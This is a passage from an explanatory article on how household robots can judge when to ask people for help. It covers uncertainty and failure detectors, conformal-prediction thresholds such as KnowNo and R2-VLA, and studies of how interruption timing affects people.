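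Unfamiliar inputs also aren't always dangerous. One distance score almost always flagged an instruction with a typo in an unimportant word, and mild camera noise raised another score without any observed drop in success. More worryingly, when the instruction changed partway through a task, a rewording with the same meaning raised the scores more reliably (0.90 to 0.97, where 0.5 is chance) than inserting "do not" (0.63 to 0.83). An unfamiliarity score is therefore a poor way for the robot to notice when Ana calls out "Don't put that in the sink".

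If the robot scores the cameras, the instruction and the arm's position separately, it can at least ask a more specific question. It could tell Ana that it doesn't recognise the carafe, or that the fruit bowl is blocking its view. *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) similarly separates new sights, ambiguous language and mismatches between the two, and has the robot reason further about partly unfamiliar cases before giving up.

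### Why ThriftyDAgger uses two tests

A robot can also fail at something it knows well. After a winter of carrying the carafe, it may still knock over a glass when it puts the carafe on a crowded shelf. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "bottlenecks" for familiar places that leave little room for error. The robot in that study asked a person to take over when either of two scores passed its threshold.

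The novelty score was the variance of the movements proposed by several copies of the policy. The risk score was 1 minus a learned estimate of the chance of eventually reaching the goal, with distant successes counting for less. The robot had to check novelty first because a risk estimate is reliable only in situations similar to those it learned from. Novelty should trigger the question when the robot first lifts the carafe, but only risk can trigger it at the crowded shelf months later.

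Hoque and colleagues tried the novelty and risk tests on a simulated arm that threaded a ring over a cylinder. After training with both tests, the robot succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts. Removing either test from training reduced that to 49. With a person available to take over, it succeeded in all 20 attempts, compared with 18 without the risk test and 12 without the novelty test. In another study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. The robots finished 9.2 tasks on average, against 5.1 with the next best method, and the players found more pairs in the game.

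The robot set its thresholds according to how often the supervisor would accept requests. If the limit was 1% of time steps, it set each threshold at the top 1% of the scores it had seen so far. Each attempt had about 100 steps, so this still meant 1.35 takeovers per attempt. The method also limits how often the robot asks without fixing a level of risk, so a robot in a very safe kitchen would keep asking about its most unusual 1% of steps. And the supervisor took over the controls, which Ana can't do by calling out from her desk.

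### INSIGHT: learning when a VLA needs help

*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) trains a separate small network to recognise patterns of uncertainty that precede failure. The robot is controlled by π₀-FAST, a vision-language-action model that produces movements as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model produces words. For each token, INSIGHT records the entropy, how improbable the chosen token was, and estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The epistemic estimate is K / Σ(αₖ + 1), where the αₖ are the raw scores of the K leading tokens before the model converts them to probabilities. This estimate is large when all the raw scores are low, which the probabilities may not show because they always add up to one.

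A transformer, the type of network behind language models, takes these four numbers for every token in a short burst of movement and outputs a probability that the robot needs help. It has about 300,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

The researchers compared two ways of labelling the detectors' training data. For strong labels, an expert judged at every step whether the proposed movement would advance the task. For weak labels, they recorded only whether the whole attempt succeeded, and assumed that a failed attempt contained at least one step where the robot should have asked. A real robot arm in a toy kitchen made 160 attempts at four tasks, such as putting corn in a pot, and another 469 attempts with moved or unfamiliar objects. The table shows how well detectors trained on the 160 attempts matched the expert's step-by-step labels. The researchers set the entropy threshold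 aiming to miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help.

| Detector | Needed help caught, familiar set-ups | Alarms that were right, familiar set-ups | Needed help caught, changed set-ups | Alarms that were right, changed set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSIGHT, strong labels | 78% | 80% | 43% | 73% |
| INSIGHT, weak labels | 19% | 85% | 10% | 71% |
| Entropy threshold | 82% | 32% | 75% | 45% |

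With strong labels, INSIGHT was much better than the threshold at avoiding unneeded questions. But when objects had moved or were new, which is when asking before trying matters most, it missed more than half of the steps where the robot needed help. Training on both sets of attempts raised the share it caught to 70% on the combined data, but that training included the changed set-ups, so they were no longer new to it.

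The version trained with strong labels also raised its first alarm earlier in failing attempts, at step 5.6 on average, compared with 7.9 for the version trained with weak labels. But it raised more alarms in successful attempts, averaging 0.71 per attempt compared with 0.12. Karli and colleagues measured whether alarms matched the labels, but not whether a person's help then saved the task. With the carafe, INSIGHT might detect the gripper drifting away from the neck, but it probably wouldn't detect that the carafe is too heavy unless the weight had already disturbed the movement.

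### VLAConf: estimating the chance of success

Ana's calculation needs a probability, which an alarm doesn't supply. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a VLA's internal features to estimate the chance that an attempt will succeed, without changing the model. The method also works for models that produce continuous movements and have no token probabilities.

One method estimates how often similar moments occurred in successful demonstrations. It assigns each moment a random string of +1s and −1s and trains a small network to reproduce the string from the features of the robot's vision-language-action (VLA) model. If a situation occurs once, the network can learn its string exactly. If it occurs n times with different strings, the best prediction is their average. The signs partly cancel, so the expected squared size of each entry is 1/n. A large output therefore means that few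 successful demonstrations resembled the current moment. The network also receives the step number, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after a lift.

A two-parameter curve then converts the score into a probability. Huang and colleagues fitted the curve on 50 attempts with known outcomes from each set of simulated tasks and tested it on the other 450. With a VLA called π₀.₅, the expected calibration error was 0.037 before the robot moved and 0.062 halfway through. Always predicting the average success rate gave a lower error, 0.017, but couldn't distinguish a good attempt from a bad one. VLAConf ranked a failing attempt as riskier than a successful one 87.6% of the time. However, the researchers located the halfway point of successful attempts only after they ended, which a working robot couldn't do.

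In another simulated test, a stronger policy briefly took over in the 10% of attempts with the lowest confidence, and the success rate rose from 88.7% to 94.7%. When it took over in 30% of attempts, the success rate was only 92.0%, so extra help sometimes did harm. The researchers chose these attempts after seeing each one in full, and no person helped the robot.

The results on a real arm are weaker. The table gives the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. The last column gives the score from always predicting each task's success rate, which is known only afterwards.

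| Task | Successes | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score of a constant prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.101 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Put a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.053 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.158 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the signal remains informative on real attempts. By this measure, though, it was no more informative than the difficulty of each task. A manufacturer would need to show that such a number separates good lifts from bad ones with real glass before using it as p for the carafe.

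### Whether the robot can undo the result

None of these scores measures whether the household could recover from a failure. ThriftyDAgger's risk score treats a jammed ring and a smashed carafe the same way, as failures to reach the goal. Karli and colleagues observed that their strongly trained detector often raised an alarm before a failure became irreversible, but they didn't train it to predict when that would happen.

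A robot could estimate whether an action is reversible, meaning whether it could get back to where it started. It could lift the carafe a centimetre above a folded towel and set it down again, but it couldn't undo a fall onto tiles. With this estimate, the robot would know to ask before carrying the carafe away from the table, while an answer can still help. The estimate wouldn't show how likely a fall is, and it would miss any permanent damage that the robot's model of the world leaves out.

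### Confident errors

A robot makes a confident error when its uncertainty is low and its action is wrong. Suppose Ben is distracted and tells it to heat soup in a metal bowl in the microwave. The order is clear, so the planner assigns most of the probability to one action. Several copies of the policy may produce the same movement because they all learned it from the same demonstrations with ceramic bowls. A success predictor may correctly predict that the bowl will end up in the microwave, which is what it learned to count as success.

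Measuring distance from the training data has a better chance. In the closest test, Keller and colleagues paired a familiar scene with a familiar instruction from another task, whose objects were missing. Scores based on the picture or the instruction alone did no better than chance. Those based on the whole policy reached 0.93 and 1.00, and disagreement between copies reached 0.97. So a robot can detect that familiar parts don't belong together. But Ben's instruction matches what is on the counter, and a metal bowl may look much like the ceramic ones. Even if the score rose, it would reflect an unusual combination, not the risk of sparks. If someone had once demonstrated the task with a metal bowl, the score would fall.

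Estimating whether an action can be undone has a similar weakness. Putting a metal bowl in a microwave and pressing start both seem reversible, because the robot can take the bowl out and press stop. It would ask before pressing start only if its model included sparks and fire. The robot needs to know that metal in a microwave can cause them, either from a planner that can recall this fact or from a fixed rule.

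Failure detectors make confident errors too. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines a check on the policy's internal features with a check on whether successive plans agree, and describes real failures in which both checks looked normal for too long. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, which made semantic changes to the tasks, π₀.₅ succeeded in 96.6% of attempts. VLAConf's calibration error and Brier score during execution were both 0.034, the same as the failure rate. One would expect these scores from a predictor that was almost certain of success on every attempt, including the failures. Such a predictor would give a household no warning before an accident, despite its very low calibration error.

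### Why low uncertainty isn't permission

Suppose Ana and Rosa own identical chipped carafes, and Ana tells the robot to throw out the one on the table. She can authorise this only if the carafe is hers. But it looks and feels the same whichever woman owns it, and the route to the bin is the same. Any score computed from the image, the instruction and the arm's sensors will therefore also be the same, so the robot can't use it to tell whether Ana's permission is enough.

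Designers could add a record of who owns what, so that the robot can ask when it is unsure who owns something. Once it learns that the carafe is Rosa's, that uncertainty also disappears, but the robot still needs her permission.

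## Can a threshold guarantee success without constant questions?

A designer who has picked an uncertainty score still has to decide how high the score can go before the robot asks Ana about the carafe. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses cases with known answers to set this threshold, so that the robot reaches a success rate the designer has chosen. It can guarantee that rate under certain conditions, but it doesn't limit how many questions the robot needs to ask to reach it, and in the published tests the robots asked many.

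In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used the method with language-model planners and were, as far as they knew, the first to do so. Liang and colleagues later compared their own planner with this system, called KnowNo.

### How KnowNo sets its threshold

KnowNo's language model writes four possible next steps for an instruction. The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", shuffles all five and asks the model for the letter of the right one. The probability the model gives each letter is its confidence in that option. Ren and colleagues use letters because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length. In a simulated test with vague quantities such as "a few blocks", the robot asked 79% of the time when they scored letters and every time when they scored sentences.

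These confidences may be badly wrong, so the next step is to check them against N calibration cases in which someone has marked the right option. Each case gets a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option. A high score means the model nearly overlooked the right answer. The designer sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one in position

⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where ε is the acceptable failure rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q. For a new instruction, the prediction set contains every option in which the model's confidence is at least 1 − q. If the set holds exactly one option, the robot carries it out. If it holds more than one, the robot asks the person to choose between them. (It also asks if the set is empty.)

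Suppose there are nine calibration cases, the target is 80%, and the model's confidence in the right option was 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.15. Subtracting each confidence from 1 gives scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.85. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.60, so the set includes every option with a confidence of at least 0.40.

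Ana now says, "Put the carafe away." The model gives the sideboard 0.48, the kitchen 0.42 and everything else 0.10 in total. Two options pass the threshold, so the robot asks which she means. If she adds that the carafe needs washing, the kitchen might get 0.78 and the sideboard 0.17. Only the kitchen passes, so the robot goes ahead without asking.

With a target of 90%, the position is 9 and the minimum confidence drops to 0.15. The sideboard now passes in the second case too, so the robot asks whether a dirty carafe belongs there. A target of 95% would need a tenth score, but there are only nine, so the robot would have to include every option and ask every time. To avoid this, it needs at least 19 cases for a 95% target and 99 for a 99% target.

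The guarantee comes from ranking the new instruction's score against the nine old ones. If the new instruction comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of the ten positions. It therefore has an 80% chance of being no higher than the eighth-lowest old score. When it is, the set includes the right option, and the robot either carries out that option or offers it to Ana, who picks it.

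Two different events count as failures under the guarantee. If the set contains a single option and it is wrong, the robot carries it out without asking. If the set contains several options, all wrong, the robot asks, and the person sees that none is right and stops it. A 20% failure rate could therefore consist mostly of abandoned chores, mostly of wrong actions, or of a mix.

The 80% is also an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected. A real robot is calibrated on only one set, and an unlucky set can leave its success rate below 80%. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate a little more strictly, so that the guarantee holds for 99% of possible calibration sets. With 400 cases and an 85% target, they calibrate for about 89%.

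### Tasks with several steps

Clearing a table involves a series of decisions, and each one affects the next. If the robot had a separate 75% guarantee for each of three steps and its errors were independent, it might complete the whole task only 42% of the time.

Ren and colleagues solve this by treating a whole task as one calibration case. The task's score is the model's confidence in the right option at the weakest step, where that confidence was lowest. If the confidences were 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the score is 0.5. The robot then applies the threshold set from these scores at every step of a new task. If the right option passes at the weakest step, it passes at all the others, so the guarantee covers the whole task. A wrong step could lead the robot into situations that the calibration data don't cover, but by then the task already counts as a failure.

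This makes the robot ask more questions, because one hard step in each calibration task is enough to lower the minimum confidence an option needs at every step. More options then pass even at the easy steps.

### How many questions KnowNo asked

Ren and colleagues tested the several-step version on a robot arm that sorted three toy food items onto two plates, one for foods a simulated person liked and one for foods they disliked. The robot's prompt included only some of these preferences. For example, it might list corn and pears as foods the person liked, and the robot would have to work out where to put a waffle. They ran 50 trials of each method.

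In the other test, a mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched, stored or threw away items from a counter. Some instructions were clear, some ambiguous and some potentially unsafe, such as one to put "the bowl" in the microwave when one of the bowls was metal. The table includes a simpler rule that adds options, starting with the most likely, until their total confidence passes a fixed level. Ren and colleagues tuned that level in simulation to get as many plans right as KnowNo did.

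| Test | Method | Right plan | Task completed | How often the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, 75% target | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| | Simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| | No help | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen, 85% target | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | No help | 62% | 51% | Never |

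KnowNo nearly doubled the success rate in the sorting test, with fewer questions than the simpler rule. But it still asked in more than half of the steps, and only 8% of trials had no questions. With that much asking, it completed 75% of tasks correctly. Many of the questions were necessary because the robot lacked the information, but the test didn't measure how many were unnecessary.

The kitchen robot chose actions well enough to meet its 85% target, but it completed only 76% of the tasks, which is the success rate Ana would see. The guarantee covers only the choice of action, and the robot's arm carried out about 86% of the chosen actions successfully.

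A robot with a weaker language model can meet the same success target by asking more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their model with GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E whatever they stood for, the share of right plans on the kitchen tasks stayed at 87%, but the robot asked for help in 86% of tasks, up from 67%. A robot that always asked would meet any target as long as the right answer was among the options, so a guaranteed success rate is not evidence that the robot understands much.

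The guarantee also allows lucky guesses. In one test, KnowNo was told to put "the soda" in the drawer when there was a Coke and a Sprite, and both a top and a middle drawer. It chose the Coke and the top drawer without asking. This was what the person wanted, but Ren and colleagues say the model was biased towards top drawers. In a household that keeps its drinks in the middle drawer, the same bias would make the robot fail to ask when it should, every time.

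### What introspective planning changed

Liang and colleagues kept KnowNo's calibration and tried to improve the confidences that go into it. They gave a language model 400 tasks with the right options marked and had it explain why those options were right. The planner retrieves the three most relevant explanations before it scores the options for a new instruction. The right option then tends to get a higher confidence. This lowers the calibration scores and raises the minimum confidence an option needs to enter the set, so fewer wrong options get in.

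With the same 85% target, introspective planning asked on 63.0% of the safety-focused tasks, compared with 77.5% for KnowNo, and cut the overask rate from 51.3% to 6.4%. Its success rate was slightly higher, at 87.5% compared with 84.5%. Success here means that the right option was in the set; the tests did not involve a moving robot. Better reasoning can therefore remove most of the unneeded questions while keeping the guarantee.

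However, 21.6% of the choices this planner made without asking were wrong, compared with 3.8% for its most accurate version, which doesn't use conformal prediction and offers no guarantee. That version lists the options it considers valid, and the list included the right one in 96.5% of cases.

A target of 85% also allows errors 15% of the time, which is part of the explanation. Conformal prediction is designed to produce the smallest sets that meet the target, so it drops options, which also reduces questions, until the error rate is close to 15%. A designer could raise the target, but the sets would then include more wrong options. Liang and colleagues describe the gap between the two versions as a limitation for future work to reduce.

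### R2-VLA: testing the threshold on whole attempts

KnowNo needs a list of options, which a VLA doesn't produce. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) presents R2-VLA, which runs a VLA through whole tasks at several thresholds and counts how often it fails.

The robot in this system has a memory of demonstrations. At each decision, it retrieves the four stored moments whose camera images look most like the current one, and the VLA uses them as examples without retraining. Relevant examples don't always help. In one simulated run, the robot retrieved demonstrations of the right task, putting a bowl on a cabinet, and still moved the bowl away from the cabinet.

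R2-VLA therefore adds a small network that predicts the action error, meaning how far the VLA's proposed movement is from the one an expert would make. This is the root-mean-square difference after dividing each dimension by its usual spread, so that shifts, rotations and gripper movements count on the same scale. During training, Liu and colleagues sometimes gave the VLA misleading examples, such as moments from another task or the wrong stage of the same task. The network could then learn which of these led to bad movements and which the VLA could ignore. With π₀-FAST, the VLA used in INSIGHT, this cut the ask rate from 61.7% to 49.0% of decisions and raised success slightly, from 70.5% to 72.0%.

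If the predicted error is at or below a threshold λ, the robot acts. If it is higher, the robot asks the expert to supply the movement, so a yes from Ana wouldn't answer the request.

To find out how likely the robot is to fail a task, Liu and colleagues run it through the same calibration tasks with each of ten candidate thresholds, because an action error of, say, 0.8 doesn't show this. They have to test every candidate because each answer changes what happens next, and a higher threshold doesn't always mean fewer questions.

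R2-VLA counts the failures for each candidate threshold and applies a binomial test. The test calculates p, the probability of seeing so few failures by luck if the true failure rate were exactly at the limit ε. If p is very small, the true rate is probably below the limit. Testing more candidates makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck, so R2-VLA uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ, the acceptable chance of passing any bad threshold, by the number of candidates. A threshold passes if its p is no higher than the result. R2-VLA then uses the passing threshold with the lowest ask rate.

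Suppose a manufacturer tests five thresholds with 50 runs each, accepts a failure rate of 15% and sets δ at 0.1. Each threshold then passes only if p is at most 0.1 / 5 = 0.02. The failures and ask rates below are invented.

| Threshold | Failures in 50 runs | p | Result | Share of decisions in which the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0 | 0.0003 | Pass | 70% |
| Second | 1 | 0.003 | Pass | 52% |
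| Third | 2 | 0.014 | Pass | 38% |
| Fourth | 3 | 0.046 | Fail | 27% |
| Highest | 6 | 0.36 | Fail | 15% |

The manufacturer would choose the third threshold. The fourth failed in 6% of its runs, below the 15% limit, but 50 runs are too few to rule out luck when several thresholds are being tested. It would have passed if it had been the only candidate, because its p-value of 0.046 is below 0.1.

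With few calibration runs, then, a robot has to ask more than it needs to, just to prove that it is good enough. Liu and colleagues found that R2-VLA asked in 55.1% of decisions with 50 calibration runs and in 45.9% with 400, while its success rate stayed at about 72%.

The tests of R2-VLA used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for a robot arm, with 100 runs per task. These results are for π₀-FAST, with 200 calibration runs and δ at 0.05. The four groups of tasks test different kinds of generalisation, and the last group has longer tasks.

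| LIBERO tasks | Target | Success without help | Success with R2-VLA | Decisions in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 80% | 74.5% | 83.2% | 44.6% |
| Object | 80% | 72.0% | 78.9% | 43.2% |
| Goal | 80% | 70.4% | 83.1% | 41.7% |
| Long | 40% | 34.2% | 42.7% | 66.3% |

Across three VLAs, the robot met its target in 11 of 12 comparisons. The timing of its questions also helped. R2-VLA averaged 72.0% success, compared with 65.5% for a version that asked just as often but at random, and 62.8% without help. A version that used the entropy of the VLA's actions to decide when to ask, with the same kind of calibration, reached 70.2% but asked in 59.1% of decisions.

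Even so, the expert supplied almost half of the movements, and the average success rate rose by only 9.2 percentage points. With the other two VLAs, the robot asked for help less often, in 20.8% and 33.3% of decisions, and the success rate rose by about 11 points for each. One task contains many decisions, so even the lowest of these rates would mean repeated calls for help while the robot carried a single carafe. Ana couldn't work from home with that many interruptions. A remote operator who was already watching might be able to answer them, but that would be closer to shared control than to asking before trying.

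### Remembering corrections

R2-VLA asks for help less often the more it is used. Whenever the expert helps, the system stores the situation and the expert's movement, and after each round of use it adds these corrections to the demonstrations it can retrieve. If someone once guided the arm around the neck of the carafe, the robot could retrieve that movement the next time it was about to reach for the handle.

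Liu and colleagues report that over successive rounds with π₀-FAST, success rose and the ask rate fell in all four task groups, without any change to the VLA. After the first update, every group met its target.

The new memories change how the robot behaves, so the guarantee no longer holds for the old threshold. R2-VLA has to test its candidates again on fresh runs after every update, and divide δ among the planned rounds to keep the overall chance of a bad threshold below 5%. With five rounds and ten candidates, a threshold would need a p of at most 0.001 to pass, compared with 0.005 for a single round.

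At the default settings, each update needs 200 runs for each of ten thresholds, or 2,000 in all, with an expert on hand throughout. This is feasible in a simulator, which can reset every object instantly, but a household would never do it. A manufacturer could do it in a test kitchen, but the robot would then be calibrated to that kitchen rather than to the home where it will work.

### When the home differs from the calibration cases

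Both methods assume that new tasks come from the same mixture as the calibration tasks. Ren and colleagues suggest collecting the calibration cases in the user's own home and having the user say what they meant. Labelling 400 examples took them about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for tasks with several steps, so this is possible, if tedious. But the mixture would change as the family buys new things, Rosa moves in and Mia starts leaving her toys in the hall.

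*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) lists three ways robot data violate the usual assumptions: one decision affects the next, conditions change, and experts give feedback only some of the time. KnowNo's whole-task scores deal with the first. For the other two, the paper extends a form of conformal prediction that keeps adjusting during use, so it can work with occasional feedback.

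If the cases change after calibration, the guarantee weakens by at most the size of the change. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026), which applies the method to mathematical optimisation, proves that a guarantee of 1 − α weakens to 1 − α − ρ if the total variation distance between the old and new cases is at most ρ. This distance is the largest difference between the old and new probabilities of any event. The same reasoning works for a robot. If one household task in ten is of a kind missing from the calibration data, and the rest are unchanged, ρ is 0.1 and an 85% guarantee becomes 75%.

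This is a problem for a robot that is supposed to ask before trying something new. The 75% covers familiar and new tasks together, and the robot could fail every new task without breaking the guarantee. For the new tasks alone, ρ is 1 and there is no guarantee. A threshold calibrated on plates and tumblers may still work for the first glass carafe, but that isn't guaranteed.

Liang and colleagues tested KnowNo on 100 written tasks with unfamiliar objects and instructions. The set included the right option 85% of the time with GPT-4, which matched the target, and 80% of the time with GPT-3.5. Both figures were 83% on familiar tasks, so new objects did no obvious harm, although a difference of a few points on 100 tasks could easily be chance. The tasks described each scene in words, so the planner never had to recognise an unfamiliar object through a camera.

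R2-VLA's results suggest that calibration may not carry over perfectly even within a simulator. With 200 calibration runs, ten candidate thresholds and a 20% failure limit, a threshold can pass only if at most 25 runs fail, a success rate of at least 87.5%. In the evaluation, the three groups with that limit succeeded in 78.9% to 83.2% of runs. Some of this drop could be luck, because choosing the passing threshold with the fewest questions tends to favour one that did better in calibration by chance. The evaluation also used separate starting positions, which may have been harder. Liu and colleagues suggest that the limited number of evaluation runs may explain why one group, at 78.9%, missed its 80% target.

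### When the answer is wrong or late

KnowNo's proof assumes the person always picks the right option when the robot offers it, which Ren and colleagues name as a limitation. The more a robot relies on questions, the more careless answers reduce its success. The kitchen robot asked in 67% of tasks. If the person chose wrongly one time in ten, the robot's share of right plans could fall from 87% to about 80%, below the target. People who approve without looking would lower it further.

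A robot's question can also offer an unsafe option. In Liang and colleagues' test of safety-critical tasks, KnowNo had the right option in its set 83% of the time, but 64% of its sets also included an unsafe one. Such a robot might ask Ben whether to heat the soup in the metal bowl or the plastic one, relying on him to notice that the metal one is unsafe. With the most accurate version of introspective planning, 6% of the sets included an unsafe option.

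*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) says that the field lacks a deep understanding of how people use such lists, called prediction sets, to make decisions. It adds that researchers have put more effort into getting the right answer into the set than into reducing losses from the resulting decisions.

R2-VLA's expert was another trained policy, which supplied a movement whenever the robot asked. It had learned from all the demonstrations, including those set aside for calibration and evaluation, so it was unusually well prepared. Liu and colleagues prove that the robot's failure rate is at most the expert's failure rate plus terms for the errors the robot makes alone. If Ana would drop the carafe one time in fifty while guiding the arm, this upper limit can't go below 2%. The proof doesn't account for failures that happen while the robot waits for help, such as the carafe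 slipping before Ana puts down the phone.

### When one failure is much worse than another

KnowNo and R2-VLA count each task as a success or a failure, so a sock in the wrong drawer counts as much as a broken carafe. Suppose 5% of the robot's tasks involve glass. With an 85% target, it could break something in every one of those tasks, fail at another 10% of its tasks, and still meet the target. The calibration doesn't prioritize questions about tasks that involve glass.

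One remedy is to calibrate separately for each kind of object, but then the designer needs separate test cases for each kind. Another is to replace the success-or-failure count with a loss between 0 and 1, which the general theory behind R2-VLA allows. A broken carafe might count as 1 and a misplaced sock as 0.01. The binomial test wouldn't work with such losses, so the designer would need a different test.

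A designer could also guarantee that a warning system flags a chosen share of a robot's future errors. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes such a system. It learns from people who only have to stop the robot when its behaviour becomes unsafe, which is easier than showing it what to do. If the system caught 90% of unsafe movements and the robot asked at each warning, this would directly limit how often the robot failed to ask when it should. The robot could still ask many unneeded questions, and the system would have the same trouble with new situations.

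None of this helps much with rare disasters. A robot that does 20 tasks a day with a guaranteed success rate of 99% can still fail every five days on average, and the guarantee treats a fire and a misplaced sock as one failure each. A set of 400 calibration cases will probably include no fires, so the threshold would be set without any data on them.

More testing would help, but as with the gas hob, the number of runs needed grows quickly, and testing several thresholds increases it further. To show with 95% confidence that a threshold fails in less than 1% of runs, a manufacturer needs 299 runs without a failure if that threshold is the only candidate, and 528 if it is one of ten. To show that the fire risk is below one in 10,000, even a single threshold would need about 30,000 runs without a fire, in kitchens like Ana's. A simulator could supply that many runs, but it would produce only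 the kinds of fire that someone had thought to program into it.

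## What does a question cost people, and when do they welcome one?

KnowNo and R2-VLA count questions in their tests, but two questions can disrupt Ana to very different degrees. While waiting for the kettle to boil, she can answer "May I carry the carafe?" in two seconds and forget about it. If she is presenting figures to a client, the same question may make her lose her place and wonder what the robot is doing in the kitchen.

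Patel and Chernova judge a household robot by comparing what happens with it to what would have happened without it. The robot helps if it does something worthwhile that nobody would otherwise have done, or if it reduces the burden of what the residents do themselves. That burden includes the physical effort of an action, how much the person likes or dislikes doing it, the extra work of dealing with the robot, and the disruption when it gets in the way. These factors are hard to measure because they vary between people and situations.

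A robot that asks can add to the overhead in four ways. Ana has to answer, which means hearing the question, picturing the carafe and deciding. She has to stop what she was doing and then get back into it. She may supervise the robot even when it asks nothing, because she doesn't trust it. And she may have to teach it, for example by showing it how to hold the carafe.

A robot that never asks saves Ana the trouble of answering, but she has to undo its mistakes. Patel and Chernova's method, GAP, learns a household's habits by observation and then moves objects without asking. In three simulated homes, where a language model decided how the resident reacted, GAP saved a net 17.7% of the resident's actions. In another 11.7%, the resident had to move an object from the wrong place. With an earlier method, STREAK, the resident had to do 1.6 extra actions for every one they would have done without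 the robot. The simulation doesn't measure attention or annoyance, so it can't show whether a few questions would have been less of a burden.

### At a break or in the middle of a task

Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, measured the effects of bad timing while keeping the amount of work the same. Each of 50 people did 18 main tasks on a computer, such as adding numbers or filling in a form, which took about 30 seconds each. Everyone also did 12 extra tasks of about 20 seconds, in which they chose a headline for a news summary or decided whether to buy or sell a share. The extra tasks appeared in the middle of main tasks for half of the people and between main tasks for the other half.

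The people interrupted in the middle took 3% to 27% longer to finish, made twice as many errors and reported 31% to 106% more annoyance, and their anxiety rose twice as much. On a 30-second task, the extra time is only about one to eight seconds, so the errors and annoyance matter more than the delay. Bailey and Konstan conclude that holding a message back for a few seconds can avoid much of the disruption. The robot could easily do this by carrying on with the plates until Ana stands up.

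Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), in *If Not Now, When?*, studied when to interrupt someone during a task. They had 25 people watch recordings of computer work and note where each step ended. They predicted that the best time to interrupt would be between steps that most people had noted, and the worst during a step that few had. Sixteen people then edited documents, summarised videos and searched for publications. A full-screen news item appeared at the predicted best moment, the predicted worst moment, a random moment or not at all. In the editing task, the predicted best moment was just after a correction and the predicted worst was during one.

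People reported 56% less annoyance when interrupted at the best moments than at the worst, and 43% less than at random ones. They also rated the program as 43% more respectful of their work at the best moments than at the worst, although it interrupted them with the same kind of task. Timing didn't clearly affect how well they thought they had performed.

A household robot can't see Ana's screen, so it would miss most of these small breaks. It might still notice when she ends a call or gets up for coffee.

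The topic of the question matters too. *Effects of Instant Messaging Interruptions on Computing Tasks* (2000) reports that people took longer to deal with messages unrelated to their task, and longer to resume the task afterwards. Any question about the carafe is unrelated to what Ana is doing at her desk. Ben, who is wiping the table, is already thinking about what should go where, so a question may disrupt him less. Cutrell, Czerwinski and Horvitz found that people searching for something were more likely to forget what they were looking for if a message arrived early in the search. If Ana has just opened a folder to find a contract, the robot should probably wait until she has found it before asking.

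All of these experiments used messages on a screen, and Bailey and Konstan told the people they interrupted to respond at once. Ana can finish her sentence before she answers a robot, which should make the interruption easier to handle. But if she is on the phone, the robot's voice may keep her from hearing her client.

### A robot that waits for a good moment

*Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (Banerjee, Silva and colleagues, 2018) studied interruptions by a robot in the same room. The 42 participants, aged 21 to 29, built wooden structures against a time limit and had breaks, with a couch, books and a television available. A robot repeatedly came in with its own blocks and asked for help building something. If nobody responded within two minutes, it left.

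The robot approached a third of the participants at random moments. For another third, it used its camera to estimate where they were looking, how they were holding their arms and what objects were near them, and it approached once its software had classified them as interruptible for 2.5 seconds in a row. For the rest, a person watching the robot's video chose when it approached.

| | Random timing | Robot's judgement | Person's judgement |
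|---|---|---|---|
| Share of interruptions during a building task | 41% | 32% | 4% |
| Requests ignored per participant (median) | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Delay before the participant began helping (median) | 48 seconds | 21 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Rating for timing and consideration, from 2 to 10 (median) | 4 | 7 | 9 |

The delay figures cover only visits that began while the participant was building. The robot got better ratings when it used its own judgement than when its timing was random. Its figures for delays and ignored requests were also lower, but those differences could be due to chance. Timing chosen by a person was clearly better on all four measures.

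Participants in all three groups completed about the same number of tasks, including the robot's. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people protected their own work by ignoring the robot when they were busy. They also cite earlier research on hands-on tasks suggesting that interruptions are less disruptive when they don't hide people's work and people can choose when to switch. Poor timing therefore hindered the robot more than it hindered the participants.

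Good timing can also mean a longer wait. When the robot arrived during a building task, it waited an average of 176 seconds if people chose its timing, compared with 46 seconds if its own software did. That is no problem for a robot that has more plates to clear, but it is a long wait for one that has to stand still holding a full carafe.

A robot would have more trouble telling when people are free in a home than in this mock factory. Half of the participants used their phones during breaks, when the researchers counted them as free, but Ana may be on the couch with her phone because she is talking to a client. The robot in the study also asked for help with a building task, which takes much longer than saying yes or no.

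### When a question does little harm but people still dislike it

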